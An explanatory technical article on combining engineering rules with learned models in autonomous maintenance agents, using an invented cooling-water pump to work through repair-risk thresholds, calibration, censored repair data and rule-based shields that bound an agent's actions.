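# Combining engineering rules with learned models in autonomous industrial maintenance agents

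## What a maintenance agent decides, and from what information

An industrial maintenance agent is software that uses equipment data to choose or carry out maintenance actions with some independence. The equipment may be a pump, a chiller or an aircraft engine; the data are mostly sensor readings, alarms, inspection reports and repair records. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in manufacturing, includes condition monitoring, fault diagnosis, remaining-life prediction and repair planning among their tasks. A learned model, which is a statistical model whose parameters come from past data, can do part of this work. So can an engineering rule, which is an explicit, human-written condition that requires, permits or forbids an action. In hybrid decision logic, both rules and learned models affect which action the agent takes.

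The example used throughout is an invented plant with two identical cooling-water pumps. The duty pump runs continuously, and the other is on standby. A sensor on the duty pump's bearing housing measures vibration, and each week the maintenance team reviews the pump's condition and decides whether to leave it alone until the next review. A planned repair costs $8,000. A failure in service costs $60,000, provided the standby starts. That figure includes secondary damage, emergency labour and the disruption to production while the standby comes up.

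### From a vibration reading to a closed work order

The agent starts with a sensor reading, which is hard to interpret by itself. A pump vibrates more at some speeds and loads than at others, so the agent has to compare today's vibration with earlier readings under similar conditions. It also has to detect when a sensor has dropped out or its readings conflict with another instrument's. In Ren and colleagues' design, when observations are missing or conflicting, the agent can make a further query or ask a person before it continues planning.

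Many systems then reduce the comparison to a health index, a single number for the estimated condition of a machine or component, such as 100 for a freshly overhauled pump and 0 for one that no longer works. The index is useful for ranking a few hundred pumps, but it is a poor guide to what the technician should bring, because a score of 60 could reflect a worn bearing or a leaking seal. To advise the technician, the agent needs to identify the failure mode, the specific way in which a component fails. Engineers list failure modes with their causes, effects and remedies in a table known as an FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis). *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) describes how plants rely on FMEA to connect a specific failure to abnormal sensor readings. The connection is seldom one to one. Rising vibration on the pump could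 come from bearing wear, a misaligned shaft, or cavitation, in which vapour bubbles collapse inside the pump.

Predicting failure requires a definition of it. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, distinguish a functional failure, in which an item no longer meets its performance standard, from a potential failure, a physical sign that a functional failure is close. A pump has failed functionally when it delivers too little water, whereas a bearing defect that shows up in the vibration while the pump still delivers enough water is a potential failure. Good maintenance catches such defects before they cause functional failures, so a well-run plant's history contains few examples of the failures that a model is supposed to predict.

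The forecast can take two forms. Remaining useful life is the estimated time until a component no longer does its job. Failure risk is the predicted probability that a component fails within a stated period; with a weekly review, the natural period is the seven days until the next one. Writing T for the time at which the pump fails, t for now, and x for what the sensors have shown so far, the agent needs

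P(T ≤ t + 7 days | T > t, x).

Nowlan and Heap work through an example without sensor data, for a jet engine of the Boeing 737. Of every 100 new engines, about 69.2 survive to 1,000 hours and 5.3 fail in the next 200 hours. An engine that has reached 1,000 hours therefore has a risk of 0.053/0.692, or about 7.7%, of failing in the next 200.

The same average remaining useful life can imply different failure risks, depending on how the possible failure times are distributed. Suppose the estimate for the pump averages six weeks. The risk of failure in the coming week is about 15% if the bearing's hourly chance of failing stays constant for as long as it survives, but close to zero if failures cluster tightly around six weeks.

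The agent now chooses between leaving the pump running, sending someone to inspect it, switching to the standby, and repairing it. It can use the two costs to estimate the level of risk above which a planned repair has the lower expected cost, though other facts can still change the choice. A decision to repair has to become a work order, the formal instruction to inspect, repair or replace something. Work orders are stored in a computerised maintenance management system (CMMS), a database that also lists the assets. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes a system for chillers that links alerts and anomalies to failure categories and uses those links to recommend work orders.

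The decision ends when the technician closes the work order with a note of what was wrong. If the bearing is sound, the warning was false, and the technician has to record that before anyone can correct the model. The chiller records Zhou and Patel used lacked proper failure labels, and their free-text descriptions often contained jargon. They used a language model and an ISO standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, then labelled the old work orders with them. This makes the records far easier to analyse, but a label that software assigns years later is an estimate, and a model trained on such labels will reproduce their mistakes.

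### Why neither rules nor predictions are enough

Long before learned models, airlines followed a rule of overhauling parts at fixed ages. They assumed that machinery wears out and that more frequent overhaul makes it more reliable. Nowlan and Heap of United Airlines drew on years of component data that contradicted this. About 89% of the items had no age at which failures began to climb, so an age limit could not make them more reliable. Only 4% followed the textbook "bathtub" curve, with early failures, then a period of few failures, then a wear-out phase. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 airliner scheduled 339 items for overhaul, while the one for the later DC-10 scheduled seven. These percentages describe aircraft components of that period and do not transfer to a pump bearing, which is a simple part under mechanical wear. For parts of that kind, the same data did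 show a link between age and failure.

Their alternative, reliability-centred maintenance, starts from the consequences of a failure. Using yes-or-no questions, an analyst first establishes whether the failure would endanger people, interrupt operation, incur only the cost of a repair, or stay hidden until something else fails too, and then which task, if any, would prevent it. Where information is missing, a default answer selects the action that best protects the equipment until experience justifies another. The cooling-water pumps show why consequences come first. If the duty pump fails, the standby keeps the plant cooled, so the failure only costs $60,000. But the standby can fail unnoticed because it is not running. For hidden functions like this, Nowlan and Heap prescribe inspections solely to find failures that have already happened.

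Rule-based expert systems brought explicit rules like these into software in the 1970s and 1980s. Their developers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules, and a separate inference procedure applied the rules to each case. Similar rules still run in building-monitoring systems. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses 118 of them, covering air handlers, chillers, boilers and other equipment. Each rule joins conditions on sensor readings or equipment states with "and" and "or", requires them to hold for a set time, and lists possible actions. A rule of this form for the pump might fire when the pump has been running for two hours with either its vibration or its bearing temperature above the limit.

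A threshold rule catches only the problems that engineers foresaw, at the level they chose. With a vibration limit of 7 millimetres per second, a pump that has climbed from 2 to 6 in a month raises no alarm, but one that has run steadily at 7.1 for years does. An engineer can add a rule about trends, and probably should. But someone still has to anticipate every other pattern, such as vibration and motor current drifting slightly together when neither change is remarkable alone, and write a rule for it. Even a rule that fires correctly may not identify the fault. In a data-centre cooling example from De Silva and colleagues, the cause of an alert may be a blocked valve, a closed isolation valve, a slipping belt or vanes at the wrong angle.

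A learned model may well pick up the slow drift. But its output is a number about the pump, and much of the decision depends on other facts, such as whether the store has a spare bearing, whether the crew has a permit for the work, and what state the standby is in. Suppose the model predicts a 10% failure risk on two successive Mondays, but on the second Monday the standby is in pieces in the workshop. The right action has probably changed even though the prediction has not, because a planned repair would now stop the cooling altogether and a failure would cost far more than $60,000.

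Nowlan and Heap reach a similar conclusion about failure rates. An overhaul limit of 2,000 hours on the Boeing 737 engine would have cut failures from about 552 to 416 per million operating hours. It would also have sent about 302 engines that had not failed to the shop, raising total shop visits from 552 to 718. The failure rate alone cannot show whether the limit is worthwhile, because that depends on the cost of an overhaul relative to the cost of a failure.

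A model could also take spares, permits and the state of the standby as inputs and learn, up to a point, to choose the action directly. But if it learned from past decisions, it would learn the planners' shortcuts along with their judgement. It would also treat a missing permit as one influence among many, so it might follow a permit requirement in 98% of cases when the requirement must hold in all of them.

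### Rules, and who can relax them

The explicit part of hybrid decision logic tends to mix quite different kinds of conditions. Physical limits define what the equipment can tolerate. Failure-mode constraints link evidence of a failure mode to the responses that make sense for it. An organisation's maintenance policy sets when work happens, in what order and on whose authority. Permissions define what a particular person or program may do in a particular system.

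| Kind of rule | Example for the cooling-water pump | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Do not run the pump below its minimum flow | Nobody on shift; engineers may revise the figure on new evidence |
| Failure-mode constraint | Signs of bearing wear call for inspection or replacement; fresh grease alone does not count as a repair | A reliability engineer, on new findings about that failure mode |
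| Maintenance policy | No planned work on the duty pump while the standby is out of service | The maintenance manager |
| Permission | The agent may draft a work order but may not release it | Whoever controls access to the CMMS |

Nowlan and Heap reproduce an airline instruction that shows how a failure-mode constraint works. Bolts inside a turbine were breaking and staying trapped there. Mechanics were to listen at the tail cone while someone turned the fan very slowly, then estimate the number of broken bolts from the rattles. An engine with three or fewer broken bolts could stay in service, but one with four or more needed an internal inspection within 75 hours. Mechanics were told not to confuse the rattle with the clanking of the blades, because the limits applied only to broken bolts.

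Another instruction in the same set, on brake wear, contains several kinds of rule. If a wear-indicator pin measures less than 0.25 inch, the mechanic replaces the brake. The mechanic may defer replacement with approval from a named office while the pin is longer than 13/64 inch (about 0.20), but must replace the brake immediately at or below that length. The 0.25-inch threshold works like a policy with some margin, the approval is a permission, and 13/64 inch is in effect the physical limit. Software that stored only "replace below 0.25 inch" would have to either refuse every deferral or allow deferral indefinitely. A shield, which is a component outside the model that blocks or replaces proposed actions that break a rule, also needs to distinguish between kinds of rule. Referring a blocked action to a manager may be worthwhile if the obstacle is policy, but is pointless if the obstacle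 is the pump's minimum flow.

### From advice to action

Defining an agent's permissions requires a list of the actions it might take. Advising changes nothing until a person acts. Drafting a work order creates an entry in the CMMS that has no effect until someone releases it. Committing labour or parts takes a technician off another job or spends money on a bearing, and the plant can usually cancel at some cost. Changing the state of equipment, such as by stopping the duty pump, can take effect within seconds, and the plant may be unable to undo the result.

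The same conclusion, that the bearing needs replacing, can lead to any of these. An organisation can therefore set a separate authority level for each, which defines how far the agent may go before a person must approve. The boundaries between them depend partly on settings outside the agent. If the CMMS releases every draft work order after a day unless a planner objects, an agent that drafts one also commits labour a day later, unless a planner stops it.

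Ren and colleagues propose an architecture that routes equipment commands through the existing control system, where interlocks still block any operation whose conditions are not met. The architecture also holds any action that needs human authorisation until an approval is recorded.

### Interpretable, auditable, bounded, correctable

People who want to keep control of such an agent often ask for "transparency". The word covers at least four properties, and a decision procedure can have some of them without the others. It is interpretable if a person can follow how the inputs led to the output. It is auditable if someone can later reconstruct what happened, which requires a decision record that stores the inputs, model outputs, rules applied, action and approvals behind one decision. It is bounded if certain actions are unavailable to it whatever the model computes. It is correctable if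 people can override (reject or replace) a decision and change the rule or model that produced it.

A five-line rule for the pump is interpretable, but nobody can audit its decision if the vibration reading that triggered it wasn't stored. With a complete decision record for a neural network, an investigator can establish exactly which reading produced which risk estimate and who approved the repair, even without being able to follow the network's computation. An agent that can only advise is tightly bounded, even if its advice is obscure. These properties don't make an agent correctable, because a plant may have full records and firm limits and still depend on a supplier to change a threshold that its own engineers know is wrong.

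In principle, the decision diagrams of reliability-centred maintenance had most of these properties. Analysts could follow the questions, the answers left an audit trail, and operators were meant to revise the default answers as they gained experience. Learned models are harder to interpret, and an agent that acts quickly leaves less time to correct it. A weekly review gives a planner days to reject a draft work order for the pump. If the agent can stop the pump itself, an override has to arrive before the command does. Otherwise the operator has to restart the equipment and deal with the effects of the stop.

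## From a predicted failure risk to a maintenance decision

Suppose a model estimates a 2% risk that the duty pump will fail in the coming week. Whether that justifies an $8,000 repair depends on what the plant would gain by waiting. Waiting could save the whole $8,000 if the pump may never need the repair, but it gains only another week's use of the bearing if the bearing is worn and the plant will have to replace it soon anyway. The risk at which the repair becomes worthwhile is about 17 times higher in the first case than in the second.

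### The risk at which a repair pays

Let p be the failure risk before the next review, c_p the cost of a planned repair and c_f the cost of a failure. Take a pump that the plant will retire at the end of the week. If it survives until then, nobody ever pays for a repair. Repairing it now costs c_p whatever happens, while waiting costs c_f with probability p. The repair therefore has the lower expected cost when

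p > c_p/c_f = 8,000/60,000 ≈ 13.3%.

Much the same reasoning applies when the vibration may have a passing cause, such as a valve that someone left half closed.

A worn bearing doesn't heal. If the pump survives the week it will still need the repair, so waiting only postpones the expense. Let g be the value of postponing the repair by one interval. The pump either fails, at a cost of c_f, or survives, in which case the plant pays for the repair a week later and has gained g. The expected cost of waiting is

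p·c_f + (1 − p)(c_p − g).

Repairing now is cheaper when c_p is below this amount, which rearranges to

p > g/(c_f − c_p + g).

With g = $400, the threshold is 400/52,400, or about 0.76%. At a 2% risk of failure, the plant should therefore repair a pump with a worn bearing but not one that is about to be retired. Both derivations assume that the crew can do the work immediately and that everything at stake can be measured in money. If a failure could injure someone, the limit has to come from a rule instead.

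Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, value a postponed interval, g, at the long-run average cost of maintenance over that interval, because replacing a part a week early also brings every later replacement forward by a week. If the plant replaced the bearing every 20 weeks at $8,000, g would be $400 a week. For a bearing that lasts two years, g would be about $77 a week and the threshold about 0.15%. Their full rule also accounts for when in the interval the failure occurs, while the formula above assumes a failure at the start of the week. The difference is small for the pump, since a failure at the end of the week would give a threshold of 0.77%.

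Many published maintenance policies use c_p/c_f as the default threshold even for parts that wear out. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is a mistake because the threshold is based on costs only up to the next interval and leaves out the benefit of having a new component afterwards. In its simulation of 2,000 components with an average life of 225 cycles and a decision every 10 cycles, the best threshold was below c_p/c_f at every cost ratio tested.

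Koutas and Straub used the same kind of simulation and found that their rule, without any tuning, had lower costs than the default threshold. After tuning on a million simulated lifetimes, the two approaches performed equally well. With only ten lifetimes to tune on, however, a tuned threshold could do substantially worse than the default, and many plants have few recorded failures of a given part. The untuned rule tends to lead to repairs that are too early, because it compares a repair now with a repair at the next review and doesn't account for the team's option to wait again then. The 0.76% for the pump is therefore probably somewhat cautious.

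The formula for a worn part can also be read as balancing the costs of two errors. Leaving a pump that then fails costs an extra c_f − c_p, or $52,000, and repairing one that would have survived the week wastes g, or $400. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives a rule of the same form for approving a manufacturing capability, using the costs of false acceptance and false rejection instead.

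A developer can also search for the threshold directly. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) assumes $5,000 for a repair in time, $500 for a false alarm and $25,000 for a missed failure, then picks the threshold with the lowest total cost on the training data. The formula gives about 2.4% for those costs, far below the 50% at which a classifier normally predicts a failure. The search can partly make up for a model whose probabilities are wrong. But the threshold suits only that model and those costs, so the plant has to repeat the search when either changes.

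### When to inspect instead

The team can also send someone to inspect the equipment. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the range of probabilities in which referring a case to a person is better than letting the system decide, assuming the probabilities are correct and the person makes no errors. In its heart failure example, the system decides alone when the probability is below 5% or at least 80%, and refers all other cases.

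For the pump, suppose an inspection costs $100 and reveals for certain whether the bearing will last the week. Inspecting is then the cheapest choice when the probability of failure within the week is between about 0.19% (100/52,000) and 75% (1 − 100/400). An inspection that costs more than about $397 is never worthwhile, because repairing the pump a week early wastes only $400. No real inspection is so conclusive, so the true range is narrower.

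### What a wrong probability costs

All these thresholds assume calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the model states a risk of 0.5% for a pump with a worn bearing. That is below 0.76%, so the agent waits and expects to save $138. If the true risk is 2%, waiting in fact loses

0.02 × 52,400 − 400 = $648

in expectation, for every week that the mistake lasts. The opposite mistake, stating 2% when the truth is 0.5%, leads to an early repair and wastes $138. And if the threshold were 13.3%, neither mistake would cost anything, because both figures would lead to the same decision. Calibration therefore matters most close to the threshold in use.

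To check the predicted risks, an engineer collects past forecasts, groups those with similar values and compares each group's average predicted risk with the share of forecasts that were followed by a failure. Among 1,000 weekly forecasts of about 0.5%, roughly five failures should follow. If there were 20, the true risk would be nearer 2%, and the engineer could correct later forecasts. However, one duty pump would need 19 years to supply 1,000 forecasts, and even with a true risk of 2% a week it would have a 35% chance of running for a year without failing. A plant with two pumps therefore has to rely on records from a larger fleet, which may run under different conditions.

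A model can pass this test without being useful. Suppose 80% of a fleet's pumps carry clean water and have a weekly failure risk of 0.125%, while the other 20% carry grit and have a risk of 2%. A model that predicts 0.5% for every pump is perfectly calibrated across the fleet but wrong about every pump. The engineer has to repeat the check within groups that differ in load, fluid or age, each of which has fewer failures to check against.

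### A range for the remaining life

A weekly failure risk does not cover the weeks after the next review, which matter for ordering parts and booking a crew. A prediction interval covers those weeks by giving a range, such as 24 to 60 days, that should contain the true remaining useful life in a stated share of cases.

Conformal prediction is one way to build such a range around any model's single-number prediction. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, describe a simple version. The developer randomly splits past cases into a training set and a calibration set, fits the model on the training set, and records the absolute error in its predicted remaining life for each calibration case. The interval for a new pump is the model's prediction plus or minus one of those errors. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration cases,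 the developer uses the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 18 days and the model predicts 42 days, the interval runs from 24 to 60 days.

The method guarantees that at least 90% of such intervals contain the true value, for any model and any distribution of lifetimes. But the guarantee is an average over pumps, and the plain version puts the same 18-day margin on either side of the prediction whether a pump has a year left or a week. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier describe two remedies. One scales each error by how hard the case is to predict, and the other starts from a model that already estimates a lower and an upper limit.

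The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, as if someone had shuffled the new pump in among the calibration cases. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier expect data with a time component to violate this. Changing the lubricant or raising the load on the pumps certainly violates it, and forty readings from one failing bearing can't stand in for readings from forty different bearings. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier describe a variant that gives more weight to recent errors, but someone has to choose the weights, and no choice helps with a condition that has never occurred at the plant.

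A 90% interval cannot replace the failure risk in the threshold formula because it doesn't show how the other 10% of cases divide between early and late failures. The plant could instead ask for a lower limit before which at most 0.76% of pumps fail. The method needs at least 130 calibration cases to set that limit, ideally each from a different bearing that ran to failure, because with fewer it cannot rule out a failure tomorrow.

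### Enough warning to plan the work

The P–F interval is the time from a potential failure, such as a detectable bearing defect, to the functional failure. A warning is useful only if this interval is longer than the time between reviews plus the time to prepare and do the work. Suppose a bearing defect shows up in the vibration data eight weeks before the pump fails. A weekly review may catch it up to a week late, a new bearing takes three weeks to arrive, and the crew needs another week, which leaves three weeks to spare. If a loss of lubrication destroys the bearing in three days, a weekly review will usually miss it whatever the threshold, and the plant has to depend on continuous monitoring or a standby pump.

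The P–F interval varies from one bearing to the next, so planners should work from its short end. With a range of 24 to 60 days, four weeks of preparation would fit within the 42-day midpoint but not within the 24-day minimum.

Preparation time also changes which risk belongs in the formula. If the crew cannot start for four weeks, raising a work order today instead of next Monday only avoids the risk of failure in the fifth week. The agent should therefore compare 0.76% with the probability that the pump fails in the fifth week, given that it survives the first four. An agent that looks only at the coming seven days will raise the work order about a month too late.

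Ordering a part commits the plant to much less than a repair does, so the two decisions can have separate thresholds. Kamariotis and colleagues examine a simple rule in which the plant orders a part when the probability of failure within the delivery time plus one further interval exceeds a limit. If a bearing takes three weeks to arrive and the interval is one week, the rule uses the probability of failure within four weeks. Koutas and Straub test a similar rule whose default limit is the cost per unit of time of storing the part divided by that of being without it. If storage costs $20 a week and a missing bearing costs $2,000 a week, the limit is 1%. In their simulations, this default performed much worse than a rule that compared ordering now with ordering at the next review, at least when storage was cheap relative to a missing part, as it usually is. Performance also differed far more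 between ordering policies than between replacement policies.

### Stopping a decision from flickering

Risk estimates fluctuate with sensor noise. Suppose seven weekly estimates for the pump are 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7, 1.1 and 0.8%. If the agent drafts a work order when the estimate is above 0.76% and withdraws it when the estimate falls below, it changes its decision five times in seven weeks. Repairing the pump on the day of the first warning would prevent this, but repairs have to wait for parts and people, and in the meantime the planner books a technician, releases him and books him again.

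The usual fix is hysteresis, which also keeps a thermostat from switching a boiler on and off every few seconds. The agent opens a work order when the risk rises above one threshold and withdraws it only when the risk falls below a lower one. With thresholds of 1.0% and 0.5%, it would open a single order in the sixth week and keep it open. The higher opening threshold delays the order somewhat. Waiting at a risk of 0.8% or 0.9% loses an expected $19 or $72 a week, respectively, which is probably less than the planner's wasted time is worth. A developer could instead require the estimate to stay high for two consecutive reviews, but this always delays the order by a week and is a poor choice for failures that develop quickly.

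Bearing wear does not reverse, so if a worn bearing's estimated failure risk falls, the cause is more likely noise or a lighter load than a recovery. This is another reason to make the maintenance order hard to withdraw. The plant might reasonably require an inspection before anyone cancels it.

### Two failure modes behind one number

So far we have treated the pump as having one risk and one remedy, and a health index makes it easy to keep doing so. The three pumps in the table have the same average score, where 100 means as new.

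| Pump | Bearing | Seal | Average | Product | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 60 | 20 | Replace the bearing |
| B | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 | Replace the seal |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 36 | None yet |

No threshold on the average can separate pump C from pumps A and B, which need work. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) addresses the same problem in vehicle cameras, where one severe fault, such as a covered lens, can make the image unsafe even if everything else is fine. Its index multiplies the condition scores instead of averaging them, with larger exponents for more dangerous faults. For the pumps in the table, multiplying the scores without exponents is enough to put A and B below C, but it still gives A and B the same score, though they need different parts and perhaps different technicians.

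A single limit on the index is also doubtful when different failure modes cause failure at different levels of wear. *Prognostics for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Health Management under Multiple Unknown Failure Modes* (2024) gives each failure mode its own failure threshold and set of informative sensors in a simulation of space habitat equipment. Failure modes also don't always develop separately. *Survey of prognostics methods for condition-based maintenance in engineering systems* (2019) gives the example of a bearing fault whose vibration speeds up the wear of a seal, so a crew that replaces only the leaking seal may soon have to repair the machine again.

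An agent can avoid the loss by keeping a separate probability for each failure mode. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) predicts remaining useful life together with the probability that each mode will eventually end the component's life. It also warns that a badly constructed health index biases the life estimates built on it, even when the model that uses the index is sound. For a weekly decision, the agent needs the probability of each mode within the week, because the bearing may be the most likely cause of failure in the long run while the seal is more likely to cause one this week.

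Suppose the weekly risk is 0.2% from the bearing and 0.9% from the seal. The $8,000 bearing repair would remove only the 0.2%, so doing it now rather than next week would avoid an expected loss of about $105 and give up $400. An agent with only the total of 1.1% might order the repair anyway, because the total is above the 0.76% threshold. The seal needs a separate calculation that uses its own repair cost.

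### What a repair hides

Once the crew replaces a bearing, nobody can observe whether it would have failed the following week. Its lifetime is censored, meaning we know only that it was longer than the time observed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) studies a medical version of the problem, where the true diagnosis is known only for patients whom a doctor chose to test.

How a developer treats repaired cases can greatly change the predicted failure risk. For example, a developer might have 100 weekly records of pumps with high vibration, 30 of which would fail within the week without repair. The crew repairs 90 and leaves the other ten alone.

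| Treatment of the 90 repaired pumps | Failures counted | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as survivors | 3 of 100 | 3% |
| Counted as failures | 93 of 100 | 93% |
| Left out; the crew chose at random | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Left out; the crew found all 30 bad pumps | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Counting repaired pumps as survivals is the most dangerous error for an agent, because a model trained on such records will predict a fairly low failure risk for pumps with high vibration. Leaving the repaired pumps out gives the right answer only if the crew chose which pumps to repair without regard to their condition, but competent crews always take condition into account.

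In estimates of whole lifetimes, leaving out the repaired parts produces the opposite error. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) considers machines that a plant replaces together at fixed times. Long-lived machines are more likely to be still running then, so the completed lifetimes are mostly short, and a policy based on them replaces machines too often. The paper corrects this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each part as under observation until it leaves service. For example, one of ten bearings fails in the first month, the plant replaces four sound ones at the end of that month, and one of the remaining five fails in the second month. The estimated chance of lasting two months is then 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%. Dropping the four replaced bearings would give 4/6, or 67%, and counting them as failures would give 40%.

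The estimator has the same weakness as the third row of the table, because it assumes that the parts the plant removed were no closer to failure than those it left in. Newer methods relax this assumption a little. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026) assumes only that the lifetime and the time of removal are independent given the recorded measurements. Even this weaker assumption fails if a mechanic replaces a bearing because it sounds wrong and the data contain no trace of the sound. It is therefore valuable to record why the crew did each repair and what the old bearing looked like.

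*Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) varies how strongly past maintenance choices depended on the machine and measures the effect on learned models. An ordinary neural network predicted well when those choices were random. As the dependence grew, its predictions got worse and the maintenance schedules based on them became more expensive, while the performance of a model that corrected for this dependence stayed steady.

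Records that stop at a repair can still help train a model to predict remaining life. Yan and colleagues use the fact that, as long as a machine survives, its expected remaining life today should equal one week plus its expected remaining life next week. The model can therefore learn from any two successive readings. On simulated data, including NASA's turbofan engine set, this improved predictions over the same network trained only on complete lifetimes, especially when such records were scarce. Some machines must still run to failure to give the chain of estimates an end point.

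The last part of a bearing's life is the most informative. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (Le and Nguyen, 2026) develops a theory in which the signal in a record depends on the square of the wear rate. If damage grows with the cube of age, the first half of a bearing's life contains only 1/32 of the signal, so a plant that always repairs bearings halfway through their life needs about 32 times as many records as one that runs them to failure.

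Repairs also make the calibration check one-sided. When the agent understates the risk and leaves pumps running, failures eventually expose the error. But if it overstates the risk, the crew repairs the pump and the false alarm looks like a prevented failure. A plant can find overstated risks only by sometimes leaving a pump that the agent would repair. This is cheapest just above the repair threshold, where waiting and repairing cost almost the same. At a true risk of 1%, waiting another week loses an expected $124, compared with $2,220 at 5%.

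## How engineering rules can limit a learned model

The thresholds above turn a failure risk into a choice between waiting, inspecting and repairing, but they don't account for conditions such as a disassembled standby pump or a missing permit. An agent needs to combine the model's estimate with rules that cover these conditions. At least five methods do this, and they differ in whether a rule can prevent an action or only make it less likely.

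### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Data flow | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Rules select the cases | Readings → rules → model → action | Enforces when the model is used, but not what it recommends |
| Decision table | Readings → model → risk; risk and other facts → table → action | Enforces a limit |
| Shield | Readings → model → proposed action → rules → action | Enforces a limit |
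| Rules in training | Past data and rules → trained model; then readings → model → action | Usually only encourages |
| Rules check a language model | Records → language model → conclusion → rules → accepted or rejected conclusion | Enforces a limit on whatever the rules can test |

Some rules select which cases reach the model. An engineer might send it a pump's readings only after the pump has run at a steady load for an hour, because the model learned from such readings, and send everything else to a person. Once a case gets through, no rule restricts what the model recommends. A badly chosen filter can hide the faults that the plant bought the model to find. If the model receives readings only from pumps with vibration above 7 millimetres per second, it will miss a pump whose vibration rose from 2 to 6 in a month.

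In a decision table, each row pairs a combination of conditions with an action. The model supplies only one of the conditions, such as whether the failure risk is above 0.76%. The model cannot cause an action that is not in the table, though a wrong estimate can still select the wrong row.

A shield lets the model choose an action and intervenes only if that action breaks a rule. This suits an agent with very many possible actions, such as one that schedules repairs for 200 pumps, because a table of every combination would be unmanageable.

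Developers can also build rules into training by adding a penalty to the training objective for each broken rule. The model learns to weigh that penalty against the other terms in the objective. If the penalty for stopping the duty pump without a standby is $20,000, an agent that expects to save $25,000 by stopping the pump will stop it. A larger penalty makes this rarer, but the model may still misjudge a situation that hardly occurred in its training data.

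In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) argue that penalties don't guarantee that an agent trained by trial and error will avoid unsafe actions, so a shield that blocks those actions has to stay in place after training. In their simulation of a car learning to drive around a block, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was penalized for every crash and was still crashing at the end of the run.

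The last arrangement applies to a language-model agent, which might read alarms and work orders and conclude "seal leak, replace the seal". A program can test this conclusion only if it comes in a fixed form, with fields for the failure mode, the evidence and the action. A rule can then reject a seal-leak diagnosis whose only listed evidence is vibration. The rule cannot catch a misleading sentence in the free-text explanation, and it depends on the listed evidence being accurate. A language model may cite an inspection report that doesn't exist, so the program should look up each cited report in the CMMS before it applies the rule.

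### What a shield does

Let A be the list of possible actions, s the current state of the plant, and Q(s, a) the model's score for action a in that state. The rules define the set of allowed actions:

A_ok(s) = {a in A : a satisfies every rule in state s}.

The agent then carries out

a* = the action in A_ok(s) with the highest Q(s, a).

Suppose the model scores repairing the duty pump highest, then inspecting it, then waiting. If the standby pump is out of service, the maintenance policy removes the repair from A_ok(s), the set of actions allowed in state s, and the agent inspects the duty pump. If A_ok(s) is empty, the agent carries out a fallback that engineers chose in advance, such as alerting the operator and leaving the equipment as it is.

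The shield can remove forbidden actions before the model chooses, which is called action masking, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both methods. Masking needs a model that can accept a changing list of actions. Replacement also works with a finished model that the plant can't alter. If that model ranks the actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked one that the rules allow. Neither method depends on how the model computes its scores, so a plant can put a shield around a supplier's neural network without understanding the network.

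A shield that checks only the present action can miss problems that the action could lead to later. Sending the standby pump away for overhaul breaks no rule while the duty pump is running. But if the duty pump has a growing bearing defect, the plant may find a few weeks later that it can neither stop that pump nor safely keep it running. To prevent this, the shield has to block the overhaul before it starts.

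Alshiekh and colleagues show how to plan ahead in this way, using a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the full rate could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3 litres.

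The engineers did not have to work out 93 and 4 by hand. They wrote the rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. In this notation, the pump policy would be

G(standby out → duty pump not stopped),

where G means "at all times". They also supplied an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model that lists everything the tank might do next. An algorithm combines the two into a game between the environment and the agent, which for the tank has 602 states. In each turn, the environment picks any water level that the abstraction permits and the agent picks an action.

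To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all the states in which no rule has been broken. It removes every state where some move by the environment would leave the agent without an action that leads back into the set, and repeats this until no such states remain. From the states that are left, the agent can obey the rules indefinitely. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

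The agent therefore always has at least one allowed action, as long as the plant starts in one of the remaining states and behaves as the abstraction permits. The shield is also as permissive as possible, blocking an action only if the abstraction permits plant behaviour that could then break a rule whatever the agent did later.

### The model that the guarantee needs

The guarantee holds only if the abstraction includes everything that the real equipment can do. If a new supply line delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve when the water level is at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the floor, even though the shield works as designed. The algorithm counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the guarantee ends as soon as such behaviour occurs. An engineer could assume a much faster inflow, but at 30 litres per second the agent could never open the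 valve when the level is above 9 litres.

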